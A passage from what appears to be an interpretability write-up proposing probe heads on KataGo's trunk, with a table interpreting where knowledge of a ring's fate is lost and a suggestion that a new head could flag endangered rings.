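| The new head succeeds on the trunk's final output | The trunk holds the right answer, but the original head misreads it |
| A head succeeds only on an earlier block | Later blocks lose or overwrite the right answer |
| Heads fail after every block | The trunk doesn't work out the ring's fate, or stores it in a form that a simple head can't read |

If the small heads fail, larger heads could help explain why, as long as researchers compare them with the same heads on an untrained trunk.

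KataGo's training on ring positions already gives some reason to expect that retraining the head won't be enough. The training noticeably changed the network's activations on a ring from about layer 21 onwards, so it altered the trunk as well as the heads. But the training could change both, and it may have altered the trunk even if a new head alone could have corrected the ownership map.

Correcting the map wouldn't by itself improve KataGo's play, because the policy and value heads would still use the trunk as before. But the new head could serve as the kind of monitor described earlier by flagging endangered rings that the value head misses.
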